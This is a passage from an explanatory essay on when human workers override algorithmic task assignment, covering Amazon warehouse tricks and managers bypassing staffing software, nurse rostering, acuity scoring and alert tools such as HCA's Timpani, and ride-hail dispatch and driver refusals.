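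Workers respond with what they call tricks, some of which change the assignment or order of tasks. A picker whose assigned route is too spread out can log out of the scanner and wait about five minutes. The system gives the route to somebody else, and the picker probably gets a better one after logging back in. Workers call this cherry-picking. The picker may be right that the route is bad, but the override only passes the walking to a colleague, which is what the hotel attendants feared from a reject button.

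Another trick is to choose which items to process first. One worker described starting with a large quantity of chocolate bars, which raised her rate quickly and left more time for heavy items such as popcorn machines. If she gets through the same items by the end of the shift, the sequence makes little difference to the warehouse unless one of the popcorn machines was urgent. She uses this form of self-sequencing to manage the rate shown on a screen, not to improve the flow of orders.

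Some tricks might be better ways of working. A stower, who puts incoming goods on shelves, has to scan each book, shelve it and scan the shelf. When one stower has ten identical books, he or she scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then shelves all ten as a pile. This could save effort, but a miscount would make the recorded inventory wrong, and the same worker said such mismatches are Amazon's biggest issue. Another worker prints the barcodes of items and shelf locations and scans them without walking to each shelf. She said this spares her repeated trips that pickers make only because the computer directs them to. But someone still has to take each item off its shelf, so her recorded rate may rise more than her actual speed.

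Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as "work games", an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. Burawoy worked in a factory that paid by the piece and found that workers made a game of beating the quota, which gave them some satisfaction and served the employer. Many of the tricks at Amazon also keep the rate high, so the researchers think the company has little reason to stop them. That seems less certain for tricks that raise only the recorded rate. The researchers also describe tricks that mainly lengthen breaks, such as asking a friend at the next station to scan an item before the system logs time off task.

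### Amazon's software for moving workers

Amazon's managers also depart from software recommendations. Business Insider reported in June 2026 that the company was testing Full Facility Load Balancing, a system that recommends where people should work in a warehouse. According to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the system forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving workers between roles.

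Amazon is testing software meant to move warehouse workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called these figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

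In July, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that some Amazon managers kept bypassing the software's recommendations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives a detailed account of that report in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026). It describes two related systems: DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station, which automatically records when workers in support roles check in. According to the documents, Amazon planned to extend its labor-management systems to dozens of fulfillment and sorting centers in North America.

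Managers complained that the software overreacted to short drops in package volume and recommended removing workers an area still needed. They also said it moved workers away from urgent work. A short planning interval can cause such problems, because in a large building, volume may recover while a worker is still walking to a new post. If that is the cause, Amazon could set the software to ignore brief dips, which would give managers less reason to override it.

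One manager asked whether the algorithm knew that Henry, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 250 pounds, was far better at catching up on a backlog than Henrietta, who was 67, under 5 feet tall and under 100 pounds. Differences between workers do matter to a staffing plan, but an employer that put age and body size into the software would invite complaints of discrimination, and a manager who informally judges by them may be wrong about Henrietta. Workers' measured speeds would be a better guide. Cheon and Erickson's interviews show that Amazon already collects these for directly tracked jobs such as picking and packing, so in those jobs the manager may not know anything the company doesn't.

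Other complaints were about carrying out the plan. Managers said the system stopped them from reassigning idle workers, and that workers couldn't accept new tasks while systems synchronized. One manager said automated staffing changes left packages circling the warehouse when they should have gone through the first time, and asked Amazon to switch the system off until it had fixed the problem. Checking these complaints takes no special skill, since Amazon's own records should show how long workers waited and how often a package went around.

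### Overstaffing and hidden hours

Some managers wanted to keep more people than the software recommended, either because they thought the work required it or to protect their own area's productivity. According to Amazon's documents, some warehouses overstaffed, edited time records to "hide" hours and used loopholes in the rules.

Cheon and Erickson heard about hidden hours years earlier. One worker told them that managers edit people's recorded activities to avoid looking bad when throughput per hour (total volume divided by total hours) is low. In a hypothetical example, an area handles 6,000 packages an hour. Its throughput is 200 packages per labor hour with 30 people, but about 176 with 34. If the manager records the four extra people under another activity, the figure returns to 200, and the area still has those four people in reserve.

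Keeping four spare people in reserve may be sensible. They cost little compared with a missed truck, and the manager may know from experience that volume will jump at four o'clock. But the manager has reason to keep them whether or not they are needed, because the department gets the benefit while the loss falls on another department or the company as a whole. A manager can find it hard to tell from inside one department whether another needs those people more, but software with data from the whole building might detect it.

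Unrecorded hours may also make the software underestimate staffing needs, as unrecorded help with trashed rooms could at the hotel. If it bases its estimates on recorded hours, it will recommend 30 people next time for work that took 34. The manager will rightly consider this too few and add people off the record again.

Human staffing decisions also have weaknesses. A worker who helped run a picking area told Cheon and Erickson that she tried to balance people's days so that nobody picked for the whole shift. On very busy days she forgot and left someone picking for ten hours. Software could apply a rotation rule every day if Amazon included one.

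### Amazon's plan to enforce the schedule

Amazon concluded from the overrides that good recommendations were necessary but not enough. In one planning document, it wrote that without limits built into the system, manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best scientific model. It also wrote that it couldn't truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. For 2026, it aimed for fewer manual staffing interventions, and its planning documents made hard enforcement the year's goal, as Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) also reports.

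Soon after Amazon first tested enforcing the software's instructions, a warehouse manager asked on Slack for someone to turn enforcement off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager replied that the team was switching it off for now. Other managers wanted warehouse leaders to be able to turn it off themselves.

An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the story's central premise was incorrect. The company said it was testing the technology at only a few American warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the software gave them better information. It said one of the sources was an early planning document that contained isolated observations from the pilot and did not reflect how the system currently worked. It also said the Slack channel had only a handful of managers and existed to collect constructive feedback.

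Amazon's reply is a good reason not to treat the complaints as typical. A channel for reporting problems will contain mostly problems, and nobody outside Amazon has published how often managers overrode the software or what happened to the packages when they did. But the reply doesn't account for the enforcement plan, because managers can have the final say during a pilot and lose some of it later. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* says it remains to be seen whether the system will work better without managers involved.

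### Sorting the overrides

Sun and colleagues' two types explain most of the packers' departures, but explaining the Amazon cases also requires a third category, local interest, for overrides that help the person or department making them but not necessarily the warehouse. The table gives the most plausible reason for each departure and another that could produce the same record.

| Departure | Most plausible reason | Another possible reason |
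|---|---|---|
| A packer squeezes a soft item into a smaller box | Better information | The packer grabbed the nearest box |
| A packer takes a larger box for an awkward order | Difficulty of execution | The item's recorded dimensions are wrong |
| A picker logs out to escape a spread-out route | Local interest | The route is badly planned for anyone |
| A stower scans ten identical books in a row | Local interest, in a better recorded rate | The prescribed method wastes effort |
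| A manager keeps staff through a short dip in volume | Better information | The manager wants a reserve |
| A manager wants the system off while workers can't accept tasks | Difficulty of execution | The manager objects to losing staff |
| A manager records extra workers' hours elsewhere | Local interest | The recommended staffing is too low |

The right-hand column shows why counting overrides can't settle the argument between Amazon and its managers. Both could be right about the same decision, because a manager may correctly expect volume to recover and also like having spare people.

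Enforcing the software's instructions could stop a manager from keeping an unneeded reserve, although hidden hours would continue unless Amazon also controlled who can edit time records. It would also stop a manager from overriding the software when they know that a dip will last five minutes. When workers can't accept a task while two systems synchronize, enforcement would make things worse because the manager could no longer work around the fault.

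## What is lost or gained when software assigns nurses' work?

On most hospital wards, a charge nurse, an experienced nurse who runs the shift, decides which nurse looks after which patients. Many hospitals now use software for that decision or related ones. Software can draw up shift rosters weeks ahead, score how much care each patient needs, and send alerts that call a nurse to a bedside at once.

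| Decision | What the software typically uses | What a charge nurse may also know |
|---|---|---|
| Roster: who works which shift | Requests, qualifications, labor rules, expected patient numbers | Which new nurses still need an experienced colleague nearby |
| Acuity score: how many nurses the ward gets | Charted symptoms and treatments | That an angry or frightened family will take up an hour |
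| Assignment: which nurse takes which patient | Patient numbers, acuity scores, rooms | That a patient seems about to worsen, or trusts yesterday's nurse |
| Alert: whom a nurse must see now | Vital signs and test results | What the nurse would have to leave undone |

Some of this knowledge could go into the software. The record shows who cared for a patient yesterday, so a hospital that values continuity can add continuity to the software's objective. A nurse could also report that a family is difficult, but might hesitate to write that in a chart the family may read.

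The hardest case is a patient who is about to get worse. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, says he can sometimes see that a patient isn't doing well when neither the lab results nor the monitor shows it. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* lists signs that software often misses, such as the smell of a patient's breath, skin tone and demeanor.

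Software can also have information that a charge nurse lacks. Scheduling systems can find patterns in past admissions, such as how weather or local events affect emergency departments, according to *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges* (Cuffari, 2026).

### Why a wrong assignment matters more in a hospital

A patient can die if a hospital assigns an unstable patient to a nurse who can't yet recognize the danger, whereas a hotel guest waits for a room if the hotel's scheduler gets the order wrong. The nurse is also professionally responsible for the care and can be sued or lose their license over it. Joe-Ann Fergus of the Massachusetts Nurses Association told Cuffari that both clinicians and their patients face a liability risk when clinicians "cannot truly question the output".

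Results are slow to appear, too. A patient may deteriorate two days after a badly staffed night, but the illness could be the cause. A hospital therefore learns much less from each assignment than a hotel does from each room that is ready late.

A nurse's judgment isn't always better than the software's. A patient can die if a nurse wrongly ignores an alert, and a nurse who fears blame may ask for more staff than the patients need.

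### Rosters and the Timpani dispute

A nurse manager can spend 12 to 20 hours every six weeks building a schedule for dozens of staff, according to *Making scheduling easier, more flexible for RNs and managers* (2026), by the hospital system UCHealth. That is 5% to 8% of a full-time job. UCHealth says that standardized processes in its scheduling software save managers most of that time.

Optimization software suits nurse rostering because a roster has to meet many requirements at once. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) lists qualifications, availability, labor rules, workload balance and preferences. In one computed test case, planning nurses and robots together gave a total staffing shortage of 53.70, compared with 58.03 when they were planned one after the other and 59.46 with nurses alone. About three-quarters of the improvement over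 nurses alone came from planning them together, and the rest came from adding robots. The method was compared with other mathematical models, so the result doesn't show that software makes better rosters than an experienced manager.

HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, developed a rostering tool called Timpani with the software company Palantir. An HCA executive told Becker's Hospital Review that the tool combines nurses' preferences, skills and experience with forecasts of patient numbers (*The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*). HCA has introduced Timpani at roughly 130 of its 190 locations since 2023, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by Wired.

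Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, wrote in July 2026 that Timpani had drastically cut the hours managers spend on scheduling, reduced the use of costly contract nurses and increased retention. HCA also says that its team began by asking frontline staff what they wanted, and quotes a nurse coordinator in neonatal intensive care who finds the tool easy to use. These benefits are plausible, but HCA is reporting on its own product, and none of these benefits is a patient outcome.

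Nurses at six locations gave Wired a different account. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, asked for 50 specific shifts over four months and said the software gave her different ones more than half the time. She also described recent shifts when all four of her colleagues were junior, and she had to delay care for the sickest patients while guiding them through milder cases.

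Schlosser wrote that more than 98% of Timpani's schedules include a mix of skill and experience. But a shift with four junior nurses and Retzloff, who has ten years of bedside experience, might count as a mix. A charge nurse would want to know whether the experienced nurse had time to help, which depends on that night's patients.

HCA and the nurses also disagree about days off. HCA says Timpani schedules nurses on an average of 1% of the days they ask to have off. Lee Barker, an HCA nurse and union leader in Missouri, said that within a year essentially every nurse at one facility had been scheduled to work on a requested day off. Both claims could be true, because at a rate of 1%, a nurse who requested 100 days off over a year would expect to work one of them.

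El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish, reports that nurses said the software had made them work six shifts in a row. If so, the remedy is a limit on consecutive shifts, which is simple to add and doesn't depend on anyone's tacit judgment.

### Who can change a roster

Nurses told Wired that some local managers could at first edit Timpani's schedules. Now they must flag a problem shift to a central team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the people involved. Barker and Retzloff said that when the team denies an appeal, nurses who try to swap the shift succeed only about half the time.

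HCA says that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions. That could be true even if the people who know the ward can no longer change its roster. A local manager may know that two new nurses shouldn't work the same night, but a reviewer in Nashville can act on this only if the appeal explains it well.

A central reviewer can see that one ward's extra nurse would leave another short, and can stop a manager from giving friends the best shifts. But central review causes delay and loses detail, and these problems matter most when a roster has to change at short notice.

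Other hospitals leave these decisions to people closer to the ward. The University of Toledo's *Time schedules and revision in posted schedules* (2025) lets the nursing director or a designee change a posted schedule as needed. Employees who want a change agree on it with the director or designee. Cleveland Clinic also works with Palantir, but describes its staffing tool as a way for nurse managers to see bed availability and staffing. How much authority managers keep therefore depends on more than the choice of vendor.

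Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. She also accused HCA of routinely deleting the data the tool used to build schedules, which she said made it impossible to audit how well the tool worked. HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired published its story in the fall.

Letting nurses compete for shifts is no substitute for a charge nurse's judgment either, because an auction can reveal who most wants a shift without ensuring that anyone experienced is on the team. *The Gig Is Up* (Still, 2026) reports that UNC Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, dropped the software BidShift after a plan to have nurses bid against each other for extra shifts caused an outcry on social media.

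### When the acuity score is wrong

Acuity is a measure of how ill or fragile a patient is. Some hospitals use software to calculate it from the electronic health record and to predict how many hours of nursing each patient will need. The hospital can then divide the total hours by the length of a shift to decide how many nurses to send.

Suppose a ward has 24 patients. Sixteen need three hours of care each during a 12-hour shift, and eight need six hours each. That makes 96 hours of care, which takes eight nurses. If the nurses are too busy to update the charts and the software rates four of the sicker patients as needing only three hours, the total falls to 84 hours and the ward gets seven nurses. Those seven now have 96 hours of work to do in 84, so they fall further behind on the charts.

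Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, calls this a vicious cycle. The shortage makes the gaps in the records worse. Unlike the managers who hid hours at Amazon, these nurses don't leave the gaps on purpose.

The union surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January 18 and March 4, 2024. Half said their employer used software to determine patient acuity, and 69% of those said the software's scores didn't match their own assessments. The union says the scores leave out many of the educational, social and emotional needs of patients and their families.

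The survey is good evidence that many nurses see errors in these scores, but weak evidence of how common the errors are. All the respondents belonged to a union that was calling for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and the published results give no response rate. Members with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The 69% is a share of nurses, not scores, so a nurse who disagrees with one score a week would count the same as a nurse who disagrees with most of them.

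In the same survey, 29% of nurses in facilities that use devices to capture images and sound for tasks such as scoring pain or assessing wounds said they couldn't change the software's assessments. That figure applies only to those facilities, but National Nurses United's *Risky Business* later presented it as the share of nurses who couldn't override AI systems in general. Where software predicted outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they couldn't modify its scores. Neither figure measures how many nurses can correct an acuity score.

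UCLA's hospitals compare their acuity tool with nurses' judgment every year, according to UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool*. The two matched 98% of the time after the first year and just under 90% in a later year, both above the nursing department's benchmark of 80%. Ida Anderson, a director of nursing there, said the comparison was meant to find and fix mismatches. She took the lower figure as a sign that nurses had thought of further needs for the tool to cover.

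This is more useful than a survey because each mismatch identifies a particular patient and a possible cause. But a match doesn't prove the score is correct. A higher score can bring more staff, so nurses have some reason to rate patients as sicker, and a hospital that wants to save money has some reason to prefer low scores. Comparing both ratings with the hours of care patients received would be a stronger test, provided the ward had enough nurses to give patients the care they needed.

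### The labor-ward experiment

The most informative experiment on nurse assignments took place on a simulated labor ward. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 24 physicians and registered nurses to act as the resource nurse, who does much of a charge nurse's job on a labor ward. The resource nurse assigns nurses to patients and patients to rooms, and can delay a planned cesarean section if the ward is too busy. A labor nurse can generally look after two patients, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room.

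The software advised on nurse and room assignments. It had learned to imitate seven other resource nurses from about 3,000 decisions they made in the same simulation. The researchers had obstetricians and labor-ward staff review what it had learned.

Each participant played four ten-minute rounds, two with good advice and two with deliberately poor advice, without being told which was which. Good advice was the action the software ranked highest, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who had none. Some of the poor advice was impossible to follow, such as moving a patient into an occupied room, and the rest was unwise, such as sending a patient who had just had surgery to triage. A small robot delivered the advice in two rounds and a computer in the other two.

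Participants accepted 364 of 411 good suggestions (89%) and 47 of 418 poor ones (11%). They accepted 90% of the robot's good suggestions and 87% of the computer's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants made more mistakes just after the quality of the advice changed. They wrongly accepted or rejected about 16% of suggestions in the first round after a switch, compared with 7% in the next. Gombolay and colleagues found a significant increase only when the computer gave the advice, and warn that even a temporary rise in errors could matter on a real ward. But participants also made mistakes on about 15% of suggestions in their first round, so part of the effect may come from getting used to any new adviser.

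These results are encouraging for a system that advises and lets a nurse decide. Experienced staff rejected most bad suggestions and typically responded in about two seconds. However, rejecting a suggestion to use an occupied room takes little expertise, and real software is more likely to make plausible mistakes. The simulation also gave the software up-to-date information on patients, nurses and beds, so participants couldn't draw on signs the software lacked, such as a patient looking sick or a family seeming anxious.

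The experiment also didn't compare the software's assignments with those a charge nurse would have made alone. The researchers acknowledge that a high acceptance rate doesn't prove advice is good. In a fuller test, software and charge nurses would plan the same shifts, and researchers would compare workloads, missed care and harm to patients.

Gombolay and colleagues also tried the robot on a real labor ward for three hours. Three staff members asked it ten questions, and three of the exchanges failed because of background noise. The robot had to read handwriting from a whiteboard, with people confirming what it had read, so it had less information about the ward than the software had in the simulation.

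One physician who tried software that assigns nurses' work thought it could spread the work more evenly. The physician said that in some hospitals, junior nurses got the next patient while senior nurses were allowed to have only one patient instead of two. This could be a privilege of seniority, which it would be right to remove. It could also be a way to keep an experienced nurse free for an emergency, and a list of assignments wouldn't show the reason.

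### Alerts that create urgent tasks

Hundreds of hospitals use programs that monitor vital signs, flag emergencies and trigger step-by-step plans for care, according to Value the Markets' *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. These alerts in effect assign work, because each one puts a new task at the top of a nurse's list.

Scientific American describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, objected to one of these tasks. A sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman who had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug that raised the patient's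 blood pressure without adding fluid.

In this case the charge nurse sided with the software, but the nurse at the bedside had the decisive fact. Hart needed training to understand what the catheter meant, but he could explain the problem in a sentence. A protocol that let a nurse pause the fluids and call a physician would have used his knowledge without leaving the decision entirely to him. Nobody can be certain what the fluids would have done, which is often true when an override prevents harm.

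False alarms also take time from other patients. Mitchell, who serves on a rapid-response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet staff had to check every one. Mitchell said the checks pulled nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Since the other half of the alerts were real, checking them all might still be worthwhile if each check took a minute. But a system that evaluates each patient separately can't account for the time taken from others. Kaiser said it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools, and that care teams make the decisions.

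UC Davis Health tested BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, alongside its existing monitors for about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed trouble much sooner in the sickest patients. The hospital decided not to adopt it, saying the alerts had no clear advantage over current monitoring.

### The right to depart from the system

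A nurse can be allowed to override software and still be afraid to do so. Seven current and former nurses on Kaiser's advice lines said colleagues who spent more than 15 minutes on a call routinely faced criticism or performance meetings, according to *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (KVIA, 2026), a repost of a story by The Markup. A nurse who hears something worrying in a caller's voice may need those extra minutes. The dispute came amid contract talks, according to *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* (Twenter, 2026).

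Value the Markets reports that, for this reason, National Nurses United has sought to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice. That protection would have helped someone in Hart's position more than a general promise that AI supports clinical judgment. It would still need to distinguish a reasoned refusal from neglect, perhaps by asking the nurse to record a reason and tell a physician.

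Other contract terms apply before a hospital starts using a system. Beebe's union contract let her request a formal discussion with UC Davis managers before the sensors arrived, although she said the managers had few clear answers. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won AI guardrails in a new contract in the fall of 2026. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) described this as a first.

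Most HCA nurses have no such contract. National Nurses United represents about 10,000 of the company's 100,000 nurses and says HCA has rejected its requests for information about Timpani. At the psychiatric center where Barker is a union leader, the union of about 500 nurses has filed a grievance arguing that HCA does too little to honor scheduling preferences. The grievance is likely to go to arbitration. A win could give nurses more of the shifts they ask for, but it wouldn't necessarily let a charge nurse replace a novice with a veteran on a difficult night.

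## When does a driver know better than the dispatch system?

A nurse usually keeps the same patients for a whole shift, but a driver for Uber or Lyft may get several assignments an hour and has only seconds to judge each one. The driver can override the dispatch system by declining a trip, but this can delay the rider and other people the driver never sees.

### Why one refusal affects other people

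In its early days, Uber immediately matched each rider with the closest available driver. It now waits a few seconds to collect nearby riders and drivers into a batch, then pairs them to reduce the average wait, according to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*. In the company's example, matching the closest driver first leaves one rider waiting two minutes and another nine. With batch matching, both riders wait four minutes, which cuts the total wait from 11 minutes to eight.

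In this example, the first rider waits two minutes longer so that the second can wait five minutes less. If the driver assigned to the second rider declines, the first rider has given up a closer car for nothing, and the second may have to wait for a third car. A driver who sees only one offer can't tell that it is part of such an exchange.

*Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lyft matches riders with drivers every few seconds in each region. The system scores each possible pair on factors such as predicted pickup time, trip duration and pay. Under exclusive dispatch, it offers each trip to one driver, who has perhaps 10 or 20 seconds to respond. Until the driver responds or the time runs out, the driver gets no other offer and no other driver is offered that trip. If the driver refuses, the system has to try again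 in a later cycle.

Drivers take an average of 10 seconds to decline a trip, so a rider at an airport can wait two minutes while 12 drivers turn down a poorly paid one, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*. Ekbatani and colleagues assume in their simulation of Lyft's market that 1% of unmatched riders give up every three seconds. At that rate, about a third would give up within two minutes.

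A platform can reduce these delays by predicting refusals. Suppose one driver scores 0.9 for a trip but has a 30% chance of accepting it, while another scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. Multiplying each score by the chance of acceptance gives 0.27 and 0.54, so the system offers the trip to the second driver. Like Alibaba's box algorithm, this method accounts for people's likely choices without identifying their reasons. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026) notes that drivers farther from a rider are more likely to decline, so distance may be one reason.

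The platform can also offer a trip to several drivers at once. Ekbatani and colleagues simulated this with Lyft data from 25 minutes of a weekday afternoon in one American metropolitan area. In the simulation, notifying up to three drivers and giving the trip to the first to accept cut the average match time from about 43 seconds under exclusive dispatch to about 39 seconds. It also increased the number of matches.

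When several drivers are considering the trip, one refusal affects the rider much less. But a race to accept gives drivers less time to judge whether they can reach the pickup point. The simulation kept acceptance rates at their previous level, so it can't show how drivers would react to such a race.

### What the platform and the driver can each see

The platform records every request in the city and the position of every driver using its app, but a driver can see what is happening on the street. The table lists some facts that could change the best assignment and ways to share them.

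| Fact | Who usually has it first | How the other side could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Many riders are waiting across town | Platform | The app shows demand on a map |
| Two closer drivers have already declined | Platform | The app explains the offer |
| Roadworks block the pickup point | Driver | The driver reports it with one tap |
| A concert has ended early | Driver outside the venue | The driver reports it, or requests start to rise |
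| A street seems unsafe tonight | Driver | The driver reports the reason |
| The driver is too tired for a long trip | Driver | The driver sets a limit or logs off |

Declining a trip is a poor way to share what the driver knows. If roadworks block the pickup point and the first driver declines, the system will offer the next driver the same blocked pickup. A report would let the platform move the pickup point for everyone. Fatigue is different because it concerns only one driver, and another can take the trip safely.

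### What drivers said in 2015

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), an early study of algorithmic management, shows how refusals can arise because drivers and the dispatch system each lack information. The study drew on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities and posts on drivers' forums. At the time, drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request and could decline only by letting the time run out while the rider waited.

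One driver got a request from more than ten minutes away, although the map showed three other cars close to the rider. The driver declined it, assuming the system had made a mistake. That may have been true, but the driver couldn't see whether there was a good reason for the match. Another driver accepted a pickup about 17 miles away after concluding that few others were working. Lee and colleagues suggest that explaining unusual assignments could make drivers more willing to accept them.

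Some drivers trusted their own knowledge of the city more than the app's. One who had lived there for 35 years ignored the app's maps of surge areas, where high demand raises fares. Drivers also had reason to ignore the maps because the higher fares could disappear before a driver arrived.

A driver who also worked for a taxi company preferred its dispatch system, which listed all the requests and let drivers choose. He knew which areas tended to have airport trips around four o'clock on Thursdays. His local knowledge was real, but he used it to find better trips for himself, and it wouldn't have helped a nearby rider who wanted to go six blocks.

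Both companies tracked drivers' acceptance rates, and a low rate could lead to a review or removal from the platform. Refusals counted equally whatever the reason. Some women drivers declined requests at night from men without a profile picture, and some requests appeared with only a few seconds left to accept because of a technical fault. Drivers sometimes emailed the companies to explain such refusals but often got no reply.

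Acceptance rates also missed some overrides. One Lyft driver had learned that the app searched a wider area the longer he waited, so he switched it off and on at traffic lights to avoid getting distant requests he would have to decline. The 21 drivers in the study had driven for the services for about five months on average, and only two worked full time, so the study is better evidence of how the rules worked than of how well veteran drivers choose trips.

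### What declining costs in 2026

Drivers can now judge many offers better because in 2022 Uber began showing drivers in many American cities the fare and drop-off location before they accepted a ride. Most had previously seen this information only after accepting, according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022).

Declining trips can still cost a driver money. In February 2026, Uber announced a new version of Uber Pro, its rewards program, with a lower acceptance requirement for the Gold tier. The starting tier, Blue, has no such requirement. Drivers in Gold and above generally earn 5% more per trip on most ordinary rides, get more exclusive requests and have priority for some trips that several drivers want. Drivers in Diamond, the highest tier, go to the front of the queue at participating airports. According to terms Uber modified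 in August 2026, the new program covers most American markets but not New York City, Colorado, Washington state or Oregon.

Uber calculates the acceptance rate from a driver's last 100 exclusive requests, including those the driver lets expire. Once a driver has had 100 such requests, one refusal lowers the rate by at most one percentage point. That matters little to a driver well above the threshold for a tier, but a driver close to it could lose the tier.

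Uber's *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates* says that requests on Trip Radar, which offers a trip to several drivers, don't count toward a driver's acceptance rate. This is reasonable because declining a request sent to only one driver delays the rider more.

Uber's treatment of safety is harder to justify. Uber tries to leave cancellations that aren't the driver's fault out of the cancellation rate, and a footnote appears to extend this to cancellations for safety reasons, but there is no similar exception for declined requests. A driver who recognizes a dangerous pickup point might protect their record by accepting the trip and then canceling, which is worse for the rider than an immediate refusal.

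Letting drivers state their limits in advance avoids this problem. TaxiPoint reports that Uber's 2026 changes let drivers filter requests by rider rating and let women drivers in more cities receive requests only from women. In some markets, Platinum and Diamond drivers can also restrict trips to chosen areas for up to two hours a day. The system can then skip drivers whose settings rule out a trip, so the rider doesn't have to wait for them to decline. But the Platinum and Diamond tiers can require a high acceptance rate, so the drivers who most often decline trips because of the area may not qualify for the area setting.

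Delivery platforms have used harsher penalties. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which couriers who often rejected orders got fewer tasks or lower priority. Local law also affects what a platform may do, including the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers automated management.

### The taxi drivers who gained from advice

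The best evidence on drivers' skill comes from *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022), a study of how taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, find passengers on the street. The paper examined AI Navi, an app that predicted demand from recent taxi records and suggested a route likely to lead to a passenger. Drivers tried it free from December 3 to 31, 2019, and could turn it on or ignore it as they liked.

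Drivers used the app in only 5% of the 62,309 searches studied, and 319 of the 520 drivers never used it. Searches took 15.6 minutes on average with the app and 11.7 minutes without it. Drivers tended to turn the app on when passengers were hard to find, so the difference doesn't mean that the app slowed them down.

Kanazawa and colleagues compared searches by the same driver with and without the app, adjusting for city ward, date and hour, and estimated that the app shortened searches by 5.1%. A second method, which used where the previous passenger got out and how often the driver had used the app before, gave a similar result. Drivers weren't randomly assigned to use the app, so unrecorded differences between the searches could still have affected the estimate.

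The app helped less skilled drivers more. The researchers ranked drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in October and November, after adjusting for where and when they worked. The app cut search time by 7.4% for the least skilled third and 6.1% for the middle third, but by almost nothing for the most skilled third. It narrowed the gap between the top and bottom groups by about 14%.

The likely explanation is that the app predicted where passengers would be, which the best drivers could already do. It couldn't help with the other skills that separate good drivers from weak ones, such as stopping at the front of the line at a red light, where people can see the taxi, and not following another empty taxi.

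The data don't support the idea that the best drivers gained nothing because they ignored the advice. The more skilled half followed 64.1% of the suggested routes, and the less skilled half followed 62.1%. No field study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure what happened when drivers departed from suggested trips or routes, so these figures are among the closest evidence available.

### Should a platform defer to experienced drivers?

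The Yokohama results suggest that a taxi company loses little by letting its best drivers search for passengers where they like, while weaker drivers do better with the app's suggestions. The results don't show that the best drivers choose better routes than the app. The study compared drivers with and without the app, but it didn't compare the app's routes with the drivers' own. An average effect near zero could come from good and bad suggestions cancelling out, and the estimate for the top group was imprecise.

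Kanazawa and colleagues measured taxi drivers' skill by their results and had no data on how long they had been driving. Results are a better basis for deference than seniority, because a driver with 20 years' experience may still be poor at finding passengers. Familiarity with the area probably matters too. Drivers tended to turn the app on sooner in wards where they rarely started a search, although the evidence for this is weaker. A company could defer to drivers in districts they know and offer them suggestions elsewhere.

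Being good at finding passengers is also a weak reason to let a driver decline dispatched trips. Declining a trip keeps an assigned rider waiting, unlike ignoring a suggested street. Choosing well among dispatched trips also requires information about other riders and drivers that even an excellent driver usually lacks.

The platform's advantage depends on how many drivers use its advice. Only about 6% of Yokohama's taxi drivers had access to AI Navi. If every driver followed similar suggestions, they might compete for the same passengers, and a driver who went elsewhere could do better.

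### Matching couriers to places they know

A platform can sometimes use a worker's knowledge without letting the worker choose. *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform* (Mao, Ming and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 40,786 orders that 161 new couriers delivered in Hangzhou, China, in July and August 2015. The couriers were full-time employees, and the platform assigned them orders without considering their experience or which areas they knew.

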